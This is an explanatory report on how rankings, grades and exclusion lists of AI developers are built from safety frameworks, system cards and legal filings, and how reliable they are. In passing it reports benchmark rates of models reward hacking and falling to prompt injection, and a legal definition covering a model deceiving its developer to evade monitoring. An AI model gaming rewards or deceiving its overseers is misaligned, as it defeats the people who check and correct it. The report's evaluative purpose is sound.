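# Screened lists of AI developers and models: how they are built from safety disclosures and how reliable they are

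## What screened lists are and who makes them

A screened list is a list of AI developers or models that someone has ranked, graded, approved or excluded by stated criteria. A developer is the company or laboratory that trains a model and publishes its safety documents. A criterion is a question asked about every candidate, such as whether a developer lets outsiders test a model before release. Investors, purchasers, journalists and campaign groups use these lists because hardly any of them could examine a large AI model themselves. List-makers rely mostly on safety disclosures, which include anything a developer makes known about its safety practices, whether by choice or because the law requires it. Many of the problems with these lists arise because the companies being judged write most of the evidence.

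### Four forms from one set of scores

Lists come as rankings, letter grades, approved lists and exclusion lists, which name those a buyer, fund or other user will not deal with. The same scores can produce all four. For example, a list-maker could score four hypothetical developers out of 100, give letter grades in bands of twenty points, approve everyone with 50 or more and exclude everyone below 30.

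| Developer | Score | Ranking | Letter grade | On the approved list? | On the exclusion list? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alder | 62 | 1st | B | Yes | No |
| Birch | 58 | 2nd | C | Yes | No |
| Cedar | 31 | 3rd | D | No | No |
| Dogwood | 29 | 4th | D | No | Yes |

Birch, Cedar and Dogwood hold consecutive places in the ranking, although Birch leads Cedar by 27 points and Cedar leads Dogwood by two. Alder and Birch fall in different grade bands because of a four-point difference. A buyer who adopts the exclusion list deals with Cedar and refuses Dogwood because of a two-point difference that could disappear if another scorer judged one document more generously.

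Cedar appears on neither list. A buyer who uses the approved list therefore can't deal with Cedar, but one who uses the exclusion list can. The same is true of a fifth developer that nobody has scored. Choosing between the two kinds of list therefore means deciding whether to allow candidates about which there is little evidence.

The main public indices assign scores and grades but do not exclude companies. The closest any of them comes to excluding a company is giving it an F, which is not an instruction to avoid it. Users who want to exclude companies have to set their own threshold, which is the score or condition needed to pass.

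### Developers and models

A fund needs a judgement on the developer because it buys shares in the company, whereas a purchaser who builds a model into a product needs one on the version of the model it will run.

Published indices often score a developer by assessing one of its models. *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2023) scored ten developers on their practices for one flagship model each, such as GPT-4 for OpenAI, PaLM 2 for Google and Llama 2 for Meta. OpenAI's score in that edition therefore measured, in effect, what it had disclosed about GPT-4. This method suits some companies badly. Hugging Face, which hosts models, received its score for BLOOMZ, which an open collaboration called BigScience had built.

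Gray Swan, an AI safety startup, lists models directly. Its Frontier Hazard Tracker covers 17 benchmarks, and iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* gives some of the results. On a benchmark for reward hacking, where a model exploits a loophole to score well without doing the task, Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash had a rate of 62.8%, against 0.8% for the best model. On another for prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions in material that the model processes, Google's Gemini 4 Argon had the best result, with attackers succeeding 2.3% of the time within 15 attempts. These are different tests of different models, so they do not show that Argon is safer than Flash on either benchmark. But a purchaser choosing between the two would not learn either figure from a single grade for Google.

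### The safety framework and the system card

A safety framework, one of the two kinds of document that matter most to list-makers, is a developer's published policy on how it will identify, measure and limit severe risks from its models. Anthropic calls its framework a Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI a Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind a Frontier Safety Framework. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, introduced the idea in 2023, and the first such policy appeared that September. Around the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish one, and four more joined them later. Twelve developers had published one by December 2025, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) notes that many of the measures in these documents are voluntary.

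Most frameworks centre on a conditional promise, in which the developer names a capability threshold and states what it will have in place before it releases a model that crosses it. For example, a model reaches OpenAI's "High" level for biology if it can give a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological threat, and OpenAI undertakes not to deploy such a model until it has sufficiently reduced the risk. Frameworks can also cover security for the model's weights (the numerical parameters, which would let anyone who stole them run the model), the timing of tests, the conditions for halting development, the people responsible for oversight and the procedure for revising the policy. METR found safeguards on deployment in all twelve frameworks, capability thresholds in nine and conditions for halting development in eight.

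A safety framework may bind its developer only loosely. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) examined twelve frameworks and found phrases like "may consider" and "as appropriate" attached to decisions as large as pausing development. It concluded that the frameworks, as they stand, may be more useful to developers working on their own risk management than to outsiders trying to hold them to account.

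A system card, also called a model card, is a document that a developer releases with a model to report its tests, limits and safeguards. Unlike the framework, which covers models that may not exist yet, the card covers one model and what the developer did with it. A card can report work such as Anthropic's biological testing of Claude 3.7 Sonnet. According to METR, Anthropic ran trials of how far access to the model helped novices, tested the model on automating steps in acquiring a pathogen, and measured its accuracy on an open benchmark.

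Outsiders can seldom check such results. Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, examined what thirteen companies had disclosed about their flagship models, in system cards or elsewhere. The companies tended to publish evaluations of capabilities and risks, but often with too little detail for anyone else to reproduce them. Only some let third parties test a model before its release. None adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with the tests, and a model that has seen the questions in training can do well without having the ability being tested. A list-maker can usually establish from these disclosures that a developer tested for a risk and what result it reported, but can learn much less about how good the test was.

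### The public indices

The Foundation Model Transparency Index is the oldest of the four main public indices. A foundation model is a large general-purpose model that others build products on. Researchers at Stanford, MIT and Princeton launched the index in October 2023 with 100 criteria, called indicators, covering topics from training data and labour to how people use the finished model. The average score was 37 out of 100, and Meta scored highest with 54.

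The index measures disclosure rather than conduct, and only some of its criteria concern safety. In an example from Bommasani and colleagues, a developer that reveals it pays its data workers one cent an hour earns the point for wages, while one that pays $20 an hour but doesn't disclose it does not. They also warn that companies may use transparency to deflect further scrutiny. They hope to influence staff inside AI companies who argue for openness, businesses that deploy models and can press for information when negotiating contracts, and policymakers.

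There is some evidence that developers disclosed more in response to the index. *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2024), the second edition, records that the researchers asked 19 developers to submit reports and 14 did. The average score rose to 58. According to Wan and colleagues, companies made new information public on an average of 16.6 indicators, so much of the rise came from disclosures that the index had prompted. In the third edition the average fell to about 40, with IBM at 95 and xAI and Midjourney at 14. The two averages are not directly comparable because the researchers had changed both the indicators and the set of companies, but some companies did stop disclosing information they had previously made public.

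The Future of Life Institute, an advocacy organisation concerned with catastrophic risk from AI, published the first edition of its *AI Safety Index* in December 2024, covering six companies. The institute's president, Max Tegmark, is a researcher at MIT. The institute collects evidence on each company, and a panel of outside experts uses it to award letter grades. The institute's stated aims included helping the public tell genuine safety measures from empty claims. According to a summary by the United Nations University, the highest grade was Anthropic's C, while OpenAI and Google DeepMind got a D+ and xAI a D-.

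The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), the fourth and latest edition, came out in July 2026 and covers nine companies in six areas, including risk assessment and governance. Anthropic again came first, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. At least three of the nine (Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek) had no published safety framework for the panel to read.

Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* notes that several of the index's panellists share the institute's fears about advanced AI. Readers who do not share those fears may weigh the grades differently. Mistral, which placed last, told Axios that the approach penalises open-weight developers, which publish their models' weights for anyone to run. It argued that its customers decide how to deploy the models and can add the controls they need. That is a fair point about who controls some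 safeguards, but it does less to explain the absence of a full framework, since a developer can publish one whether or not it releases its weights. Tegmark told Axios that the index was already affecting discussions inside the companies. He has an interest in saying so, but five of the nine companies completed the institute's questionnaire, although companies had at first shown almost no willingness to take part.

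SaferAI, a French nonprofit, has a narrower focus on how AI companies manage risk. Chow (2024) reported its first ratings in *TIME* in October 2024. According to its founder, Siméon Campos, their purpose was to set a clear standard for how AI companies handle risk. *Towards Quantitative AI Risk Management* describes how SaferAI wrote a risk-management scheme that drew on established practice and on what AI companies already do, then turned it into a rating out of five. No company scored above four, the threshold for strong risk management. By July 2025, SaferAI had switched to percentages and was applying 65 criteria to the companies' published frameworks. A score of 0% meant that a framework did not mention the matter at all, as Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025) explains.

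In the assessment that Stelling and colleagues published that December, Anthropic came first among twelve developers with 34%, Cohere came last with 8%, and the median was 18%. A ranking alone would show Anthropic at the top without showing that it scored 34%. A higher score was possible, since a developer that matched the best practice among its peers on every criterion would have scored 54%. SaferAI grades written commitments, so a developer gets no credit for good practice it never writes down. Its intended readers are regulators, investors, businesses that deploy AI and civil society groups. Its ratings page, quoted in beSpacific's *Are AI companies committed to a safe future?*, lists better risk management and the accountability of private companies first among its objectives.

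Percentages from different raters are not comparable. A rapid review from the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, a research centre at Cambridge, gave Amazon's safety policy 58%, well above any score in SaferAI's table, but the reviewers used different criteria and assessed different documents.

Zach Stein-Perlman ran AI Lab Watch alone. He worried that powerful AI might cause an existential catastrophe and tracked what companies were doing about it. His scorecard listed actions that companies could take, gave each company a percentage in each category, and linked to the supporting information. In his post *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety*, he wrote that he did not "feel great" about the numbers and mostly saw the site as a collection of information, though he also thought the numbers were far better than nothing. One reader asked what a score of 100%, 50%, or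 37% was supposed to mean, and any index of this kind should be able to answer that. Since September 2025, the site has carried a notice that he no longer maintains it, so its scores are a record of what he had found by then and not a sound basis for judging a current model.

### Who uses the lists, and what a mistake costs

A fund that holds a developer it should have avoided shares in the losses from lawsuits, accidents or new regulation, but one that wrongly excludes a developer gives up the return, which can be expensive. Lider's *Veliki mirovinski fondovi smanjuju izloženost američkim dionicama*, a Croatian report on research by the *Financial Times*, reports that large AI-related companies make up more than a third of the market value of the S&P 500 share index. Investors who had held less of them for the sake of diversification lagged behind the market. The pension funds in that report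 cut back because of concentration and high valuations, not safety, but a fund that excluded the same companies over safety would have run the same risk of lagging the market.

Misreading a transparency score can harm a purchaser directly. Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026) gives the example of a law firm that uses AI to summarise contracts and needs to know how the supplier stores them. The article suggests using the Transparency Index to work out what to ask a supplier, which is a modest and sensible use. A purchaser who treated a high score as clearance without asking questions could end up with a model that leaks client documents. Rejecting every low scorer might rule out the best tool for the job over a question that one email to the supplier would have settled.

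Regulators can use an index to see which developers' frameworks fall short of a legal requirement and to decide where to send inspectors. If they mistake full disclosure for good conduct, they send inspectors to the wrong firm. A journalist's mistake spreads further, because readers seldom see the method behind a grade. *TIME* headed its article on the institute's first index "Which AI Companies Are the Safest—and Least Safe?", although the panel had graded how companies manage risk, which is only part of what makes a product safe to use. Rankings also go out of date quickly. In the edition that The Independent covered, Alibaba Cloud ranked just below DeepSeek, among the lowest grades; by July 2026 it ranked above DeepSeek, xAI and Mistral.

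### Exclusions in practice

A search of news coverage in October 2026 found no pension funds that had excluded an AI developer on safety grounds. The search did not cover public purchasers, so a ministry or city may have refused a supplier for that reason.

The nearest case comes from New York, where the city's Comptroller, Mark Levine, oversees pension funds worth $330 billion. In October 2026 he asked Anthropic to pause its stock market flotation until it had dealt with concerns about safety and security. The funds had only about $7 million in Anthropic at the time. According to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic asked to delay IPO over AI security concerns*, they track the Russell 3000 share index, so they would automatically become long-term owners once Anthropic's shares entered it. An investor in that position cannot simply decline to buy a company's shares, so it has to change the index it follows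 or, as Levine did, put pressure on the company.

According to cash.ch's *Pensionskassen fordern Verschiebung von Anthropic-Börsengang*, Levine cited risks that Anthropic itself had disclosed and its chief executive's view that AI development should slow down. Anthropic leads both the Future of Life Institute's index and SaferAI's assessment, so an investor who had used either list to decide which company to challenge first would have chosen a different one.

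Government actions against AI developers on national security grounds belong in a separate column. The US government labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk in 2026 because, as The Business Times' *Anthropic to shift some shares into new ‘public good’ fund* reports, the company had tried to limit some uses of its technology by the Pentagon and others. A list-maker concerned with safety could well have credited Anthropic for those limits. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's 2026 index criticised the company's military engagements, and the institute advised it to set stronger safeguards on them. Copying the government's label into a safety list would therefore have penalised Anthropic for the kind of restraint the institute recommended.

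Some investors address both concerns in one document. In Paladin Capital Group's *Investment Principles and Commitments on Trust, Safety, and Security*, a group of venture capital firms commit to ensuring that the companies they back test their AI models robustly. Under a separate heading, they commit to avoiding companies that would undermine the national security of free and open societies. The commitments are voluntary, apply to new investments that the firms lead, and do not identify any developer to avoid.

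Some lists exclude suppliers because of where they store customers' data and which country's authorities can demand it. Even a carefully tested model can be excluded on this ground. A purchaser can sometimes solve the problem by running the model on its own servers, though this would not fix a model that is itself unsafe.

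## Choosing candidates, criteria and sources

### Which developers to consider

The main indices choose the developers they assess in different ways, and each way leaves someone out.

The Future of Life Institute starts from the most capable models. It chose the nine companies in its summer 2026 index partly by their standings on 11 April 2026 on Arena, a leaderboard that ranks models by which answers people prefer. It also considered whether a company was still investing in frontier models, the most advanced ones, and wanted at least one company each from North America, Europe and Asia. DeepSeek had no model in the top ten on that date, but the institute kept it for one more edition because it was still investing in research.

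For SaferAI's assessment, Stelling and colleagues took the twelve companies that had kept the Seoul promise to publish a safety framework.

Wan and colleagues asked 23 companies to submit reports on their own practices for the 2025 Transparency Index, and seven agreed. The researchers then used public information to score six more companies, chosen for their importance: Anthropic and xAI for their technical lead, DeepSeek and Alibaba as leading Chinese developers, Midjourney for image models and Mistral for Europe. They left out universities, nonprofits and any company that had not released a foundation model in 2025.

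| Index | What gets a company in | Number scored | Companies that only this index covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Index, summer 2026 | Capable models, continued investment, region | 9 | Z.ai |
| SaferAI | A published safety framework | 12 | Cohere, G42, Magic, Microsoft, Naver, NVIDIA |
| Transparency Index, 2025 | Agreeing to take part, or being too important to omit | 13 | AI21 Labs, IBM, Midjourney, Writer |

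The three indices cover twenty developers between them, but only Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI are in all three.

SaferAI's table includes only companies that have published a framework, so it can mislead anyone who uses it to exclude companies. Cohere came last with 8%. Stelling and colleagues name six companies that made the Seoul promise but had not published a framework: 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai). Alibaba and DeepSeek had neither made the promise nor published a framework. A purchaser who refused every company scoring below 10% would drop Cohere but could still buy from these eight. A list-maker who uses the scores should add the missing companies as a separate group, so that readers don't mistake their absence for a pass.

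Even the six names may be incomplete, because METR counted eight companies that had made the promise but published no framework by December 2025. It is worth checking the list of signatories before counting a broken promise against a company.

Ten of the companies that Wan and colleagues contacted have no score in the Transparency Index. They include Zhipu AI and Stability AI, which did not reply, and 01.AI, Adobe, Apple, Baidu, Cohere, Microsoft and Nvidia, which declined. One company said it did not see itself as an AI developer, and another said its team was too busy. A third said this type of transparency was not appropriate for companies that sell to businesses, which is hard to accept because the three highest scorers, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, all sell mainly to businesses. Anthropic did not submit a report either, but the researchers still scored it. A company can therefore avoid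 a bad score by declining, unless the researchers consider it too important to leave out.

A selection rule that doesn't depend on the company's cooperation avoids this problem. *Measuring What Matters* (Mushkani, 2025) sets such a rule for the AI Pluralism Index, which measures how much the people affected by AI can influence it. A producer qualified if, by 30 September 2025, it developed or maintained a general-purpose model or a widely available generative AI service, controlled its releases or safeguards, and had at least one system that the public could identify. Mushkani found candidates through news coverage, industry reports, model registries and government procurement records, and included nonprofits and government consortia.

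A fund or purchaser can narrow such a rule to the developers it might invest in or buy from, but it should still record the rule and the date it was applied. For example, DeepSeek released its V4 model after the Future of Life Institute had made its selection, so a reader who knows the selection date can see why V4 did not affect it.

### Five kinds of criteria

Most criteria in the published indices belong to one of five kinds.

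| Kind | Example | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Commitments | Does the framework define how much risk the developer will accept in each area? | SaferAI |
| Practices carried out | Did independent experts get meaningful access to test the model before release? | AI Safety Index |
| Openness | Does the developer disclose how much energy the final training run used? | Transparency Index |
| Test results or harms | What serious incidents have involved the company's products, and how did it respond? | AI Safety Index |
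| Governance | Does the company's legal structure contain enforceable commitments to put safety before profit? | AI Safety Index |

One subject, such as external testing, can produce criteria of every kind. A list could score whether a developer promised external testing in a framework, whether it arranged the testing for a particular model, whether it named the testers, whether they found a serious fault, and whether someone in the company had the authority to delay the release because of such a fault. A single criterion called "external testing" would force a scorer to combine all this into one judgement, and two scorers could easily combine it differently.

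Commitments and practices are particularly easy to confuse. xAI promised in its framework to share its evaluation results, then released Grok 4 without a model card, according to Stelling and colleagues. Scorers could correctly credit xAI for the commitment if they read only the framework, or correctly record the model card as missing if they looked for it.

SaferAI now scores only companies' commitments. Its first ratings, in 2024, drew on everything a company had published, including system cards and research papers. Stelling and colleagues give three reasons for the change. First, a framework commits a company to continuing work, whereas a paper may describe something it did once. For example, Anthropic described open-ended testing for unknown risks in 2022, but if its current framework doesn't mention the practice, an outsider can't tell whether it still happens. Second, large companies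 publish more, which could give them an advantage. Third, system cards vary in depth, even between models from the same company.

That choice affects how developers rank. Meta scored 21% in SaferAI's assessment and Google DeepMind 20%, while AI Lab Watch, which assessed a broader range of conduct, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. Stelling and colleagues attribute the difference to their focus on explicit commitments, since Meta's framework contains more detail on how harm could occur and on monitoring after release. A purchaser who mainly cares what a developer has done with its current model should give little weight to Meta's one-point lead.

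SaferAI's criteria also measure whether a commitment exists, not how good it is. A developer can score well on capability thresholds even if it sets them too high to catch a dangerous model before release. It can also score well for promising an outside audit, even if the auditor it chooses lacks the necessary expertise. Detecting either problem reliably would require access to internal documents and test data.

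The wording of criteria matters as well. In its first two editions, the Transparency Index gave a point for any clear description of several capabilities, even an incomplete one. Wan and colleagues concluded that some of the answers were useless, such as saying that a language model can do "text generation". Their 2025 version asks for a list of the capabilities that the developer specifically worked on in post-training, the stage after a model has learned from its main body of data, so a truism is no longer enough. The team rewrote much of the index in this way, and 55 of its 100 criteria were new in 2025.

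### What makes a criterion usable

Mushkani requires every criterion to be observable, verifiable and consequential. A criterion is observable if the evidence for it is a public document or an outside evaluation that anyone can inspect, not just a claim that such a document exists. It is verifiable if the evidence has a lasting address and a clear date, so that others can find it and compare it with later versions. It is consequential if the practice it covers gives someone the power to decide, requires a process or documents a change.

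One criterion that passes is "Before release, did a named outside organisation test this model for dangerous capabilities, and did the developer publish the scope, the findings and what it changed as a result?" It is observable because the evidence would be a test report or a section of the system card. It is verifiable because the report would carry a date and name the model version. It is consequential because it records what the developer did about the findings. A press release announcing that "leading experts" had tested the model would not count, since Mushkani gives no credit for marketing material that leaves out the scope, process and outcome.

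One criterion in the AI Safety Index is whether a company has endorsed an October 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it would be safe and controllable. The criterion is observable and verifiable because endorsements are public and dated, but signing does not oblige a company to test a model, delay a release or give anyone a veto. An endorsement may show how seriously a company's leaders take extreme risks, which some readers will want to know. A purchaser choosing a supplier can leave the criterion out, because an endorsement is not evidence of how the supplier works.

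A list-maker who applies Mushkani's test strictly will drop some of the most important practices because they leave no public evidence. The Future of Life Institute gives the example of spending on security to protect a model's weights, which companies rarely disclose. It looks instead at how companies assess their models' cybersecurity risks. The two are related but different, since a company could test thoroughly whether its model can hack other people's systems while guarding its own weights badly. A list-maker who drops a practice for lack of evidence should name it beside the list, so that nobody assumes the developers met that standard.

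### Where the evidence comes from

The safety framework is the natural source for commitments and for some governance questions, such as who can stop a release. A developer may have more than one. Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025 while its Responsible Scaling Policy was still in force, and Stelling and colleagues scored the second document because it was more comprehensive. Two list-makers could both say they assessed "Anthropic's framework" after reading different documents.

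The system card is usually the place to start for practices and test results, but evidence about one model applies only to that model. Mushkani applies a company-wide document to all of a producer's systems only if the document explicitly covers them all, and otherwise credits only the systems it names. Without that rule, a developer could test one model thoroughly and get credit for every cheaper model it sells.

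Surveys can cover matters that companies haven't published. The Future of Life Institute emailed 35 questions to its nine companies in April 2026, on subjects including whistleblowing, outside testing and the use of models inside the company. It added questions about each outside evaluator's ties to the developer, including money, governance and commercial dependence, because an evaluator that relies on the developer for income is less independent than it looks. The institute published the full responses of the companies that answered. An answer given in confidence would fail Mushkani's test, which excludes private assurances.

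Some companies also report to the G7 Hiroshima process, a voluntary scheme in which developers describe their safety and governance practices. The OECD published a comparison of these reports in September 2025. The reports share a common framework, which makes them easier to compare than system cards with different layouts. But the companies write the reports themselves, and a list-maker should count a claim only once if it appears in both a G7 report and a system card.

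Incident reports are evidence of harm, but simply counting them would penalise the companies that disclose most. Mushkani does not penalise disclosed incidents, and treats a detailed account of what went wrong as evidence of accountability. The Future of Life Institute, which added a criterion on incidents in 2026, considers both a company's record of serious incidents and its response to each. The institute's approach seems better for an exclusion list, because users who want to avoid harm need to consider the incidents as well as the response.

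The institute prefers primary sources from the companies but acknowledges that investigative journalism has revealed undisclosed practices. Mushkani gives no credit without a primary document. The two positions are compatible if a list-maker uses press reports to question a developer's claims and never to award points. Written policy is not enough, because it does not show how a company acts. The institute found the quality scores for Meta's whistleblowing policy reasonable, for example, but judged that Meta had undermined the policy by enforcing a non-disparagement agreement, which restricts what someone may say about the company.

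Searching all these sources takes weeks, and people miss things. For the six companies that did not submit reports, Wan and colleagues searched by hand and also ran an AI agent, a program built on Anthropic's Claude 4 that looked for evidence. On an average of 13 criteria per company, the agent found relevant information that the researchers had missed, and on an average of eight it missed information that they had found. It was good at finding details scattered across many pages, such as usage policies, and worse when the answer required a close reading of a few technical documents. It also returned material that only looked relevant, so the researchers reviewed every item. Another good reason for human review is that Anthropic, whose model the agent used, was one of the six companies.

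List-makers can also miss evidence that is not in English. Wan and colleagues had a Chinese-speaking researcher read Alibaba's and DeepSeek's non-English documents. The Future of Life Institute gave its reviewers a summary of Chinese regulation so that they would not judge Chinese companies by the American and European habit of publishing voluntary policies. A list-maker who searches only in English should note that limit for each company it affects.

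### What the law makes developers disclose

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, is especially useful to list-makers because it requires developers to publish documents that the indices already score. It took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). AGORA, an online archive of AI legislation, has the full text in *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025).

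The act covers "frontier developers", which have trained, or begun to train, a foundation model using more than 10^26 computing operations, including any later fine-tuning. It places heavier duties on "large frontier developers", which, together with their affiliates, also had revenue of more than $500 million in the previous calendar year. A small company that has not published a framework may therefore not be breaking any law.

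| Filing under SB 53 | Who must make it | When | Can the public read it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Large frontier developers | Continuously, with a review at least once a year | Yes |
| Transparency report with basic facts about a model, such as its intended uses | All frontier developers | By the time they deploy a new or substantially modified frontier model | Yes |
| Summaries of the model's catastrophic risk assessments, their results and the part outsiders played | Large frontier developers | In the same transparency report | Yes |
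| Summary of risks from the developer's own internal use of its models | Large frontier developers | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule | No |
| Report of a critical safety incident | All frontier developers | Within 15 days of discovering it | No |

The framework must describe, among other things, how the developer sets its capability thresholds, uses outside assessors, protects unreleased weights and manages the risks of using its models internally. A developer can put the contents of the transparency report in a system card. It may redact the framework or the report to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but it must describe and justify the redactions as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted text for five years. A list-maker can therefore often tell that something has been redacted, and why.

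A developer can comply with the act without having a good framework. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis prepared for legislators, the act sets no standard for the content of the disclosures. A large developer has to describe its approach to thresholds, but that approach can be vague. For these companies, a criterion based only on whether a framework exists now mostly measures compliance with the law, and a list-maker will learn more by checking what the framework contains.

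Developers send the two confidential filings to the state's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES). Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page sets out the duty to send summaries on internal use, and the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page directs developers to the same centre for incident reports. Both filings are exempt from California's public records law. According to an analysis from the California Legislature, an earlier version of the bill would have made the internal-use assessments public, but legislators made them confidential.

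The act defines a critical safety incident narrowly. Theft of model weights or loss of control over a model counts only if it leads to death or injury. A model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring counts if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially increases catastrophic risk. Harm from a catastrophic risk also counts, which the act defines as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. From 2027, Cal OES will publish a yearly summary of the incidents it has reviewed, without naming the companies. A list-maker can't use that summary to mark down a particular company, and can't treat a company's public silence as proof that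 it had no incidents.

Developers that break the act can be fined up to $1 million per violation. That is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company with revenue of $500 million, and a far smaller share for the biggest developers. Stelling and colleagues add that it is still legally unclear what would count as a developer violating its own framework. The act also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the developer made them in good faith and they were reasonable in the circumstances. This ban gives list-makers some reason to trust published statements more than before 2026, though a fine of this size is a weak deterrent.

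In the European Union, much of the equivalent material goes to regulators. The EU AI Act places duties on providers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risk, roughly the most powerful ones, and a provider can show that it complies by signing the Code of Practice. Signatories have to give the EU's AI Office a framework that, among other things, defines measurable tiers for each systemic risk they identify, including at least one tier that the model has not yet reached, according to the text METR quotes. Davis Wright Tremaine contrasts this with California, where developers publish the reports on their websites. A list-maker can find out whether a company has signed the Code, but can't expect to read everything it submitted. Signing is voluntary, so a company that hasn't signed is not necessarily breaking the law.

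New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). A list published before then cannot fairly mark a developer down for not meeting the act's requirements. The Future of Life Institute lists the act and Illinois's SB 315 among state laws in force or due to take effect. It showed its reviewers the provisions relevant to each group of criteria, but only as background and not as a grading standard.

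A list-maker who goes further and treats a missing document as a breach has to check the enacted law to see whether the developer is large enough to be covered, whether the duty has begun and whether the document was meant to be public. Under SB 53, a list-maker who got the last point wrong would penalise every large developer for not publishing internal-use summaries that the state keeps confidential.

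### The record to keep for each item

A list-maker should record the web address, date and version of every piece of evidence and keep an archived copy. Mushkani requires the web address and date, codes documents by version, and stores or links to an archived copy where the publisher permits it. A complete entry would also include the criterion, the model or company the evidence covers, and the passage that supports the judgement. Stelling and colleagues published the supporting quotations and their reasoning for all 780 combinations of company and criterion, so readers who disagree with a score can check the text behind it.

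The date the developer published a document and the date the list-maker read it are both useful. Arena's standings change often, so the Future of Life Institute links to an archived copy of the leaderboard from the day it used. Without that copy, readers could not check whether DeepSeek was outside the top ten that day.

SaferAI's assessment gave Anthropic 34% for version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, from May 2025. Anthropic released version 3 in February 2026, after the assessment period had closed. A purchaser who copied the score without the version number would be applying it to a document that SaferAI had not scored.

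## Turning evidence into scores

Once the evidence is collected and dated, someone has to decide how much weight to give each piece. SaferAI scores developers' safety frameworks against a detailed rubric. The Future of Life Institute gives experts a file of evidence and asks them for grades. The Transparency Index team counts how many of 100 items a company has disclosed.

### SaferAI's rubric

Stelling and colleagues applied 65 criteria in four dimensions: how a company identifies risks, how it analyses them and decides what is acceptable, how it reduces them, and how it governs the whole process. Each dimension counts for a quarter of the total. A company receives one of seven scores on each criterion.

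| Score | How well the framework addresses the criterion |
|---|---|
| 0% | Does not mention it |
| 10% | Barely acknowledges it, with almost no detail |
| 25% | Addresses it partly, with sparse detail |
| 50% | Addresses it moderately, with important gaps |
| 75% | Addresses it well and in substantial detail, with minor gaps |
| 90% | Addresses it comprehensively, including unusual cases |
| 100% | Meets the highest possible standard |

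The scale has smaller steps at the bottom and top. Stelling and colleagues thought that separating a company that ignores a practice from one that mentions it in passing took more precision than separating two companies in the middle.

A firm promise scores higher than a hedged one, but there is no fixed deduction for hedging. One criterion is whether a company will halt development if it can't put the necessary safeguards in place. OpenAI commits to halting development at its critical thresholds but doesn't address withdrawing a model already released. xAI writes only that it "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system" in some circumstances, which Stelling and colleagues call heavily hedged. Both companies scored 50%, so a reader can't tell from the score which promise is firmer.

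The criterion on risk tolerance shows how a passage in a framework becomes part of a total score. A risk tolerance is the most risk a company is willing to accept, such as a less than 1% chance per year of causing more than $500 million in economic damage. A company without one still sets a limit in practice through the safeguards it chooses, but outsiders can't easily examine that limit or notice when it changes. To score well, a company must state a tolerance for every area of risk it covers, either in numbers or by describing an outcome it will not accept.

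Meta scored 75%, the highest of the twelve, because its framework lists catastrophic outcomes that the company must try to prevent in each area, such as widespread economic damage from fraud and scams. xAI scored 50%. It gave figures for misuse (more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage) but set no tolerance for losing control of a model. Google DeepMind scored 10%. Its framework uses the phrase "heightened risk of severe harm" without defining it, and sets no tolerance for misaligned models, which pursue aims their developers did not intend.

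SaferAI then combines this score with others, level by level.

| Level | Share of the next level up | Meta | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tolerance described at least in words | 33% | 75% | 10% |
| Tolerance defined | 80% | 28% | 3% |
| Tolerance set | 35% | 22% | 4% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | 25% | 27% | 21% |
| Overall score | | 21% | 20% |

Meta's 75% falls to 28% at the second level because Meta scored 10% on another criterion there, which requires probabilities, and 0% on a third, which requires a tolerance expressed entirely in numbers. The score then falls to 22% because Meta describes no process for choosing its tolerance, such as consulting the public or regulators. The rest of the dimension covers how a company turns its tolerance into measurable thresholds and matching safeguards, and Meta scored 29% on that part.

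Multiplying the four shares (0.33 × 0.80 × 0.35 × 0.25) gives about 0.023, so full marks on the first criterion would add 2.3 points to a company's total. Meta's score of 75% adds 1.7 points and Google DeepMind's 10% adds 0.2. The 1.5-point difference is larger than Meta's overall lead, so Google DeepMind could overtake Meta by stating as clearly as Meta does which outcomes it will not accept. This would improve the document but would not by itself make any model safer.

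Because SaferAI publishes every score, readers can also find judgements that look inconsistent. OpenAI gave no probability but got 10% on the criterion about probabilities because it defined severe harm as thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. xAI got 0%, although its figures for deaths and damage are at least as specific. Giving xAI the same 10% would raise its total by only about 0.2 points.

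For a few scores, SaferAI counts the better of two ways a company can reach the same goal, instead of taking a weighted average. For example, a company that promises strong outside checks of its security can keep the score for those checks even if it describes its own measures poorly. The rule did not change the scores for security or for safeguards against misuse, because no company scored higher for outside checks than for its own measures.

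The last step is to take a simple average of the four dimension scores. For Anthropic, this is (26 + 21 + 41 + 49) ÷ 4 = 34.25, which rounds to 34%.

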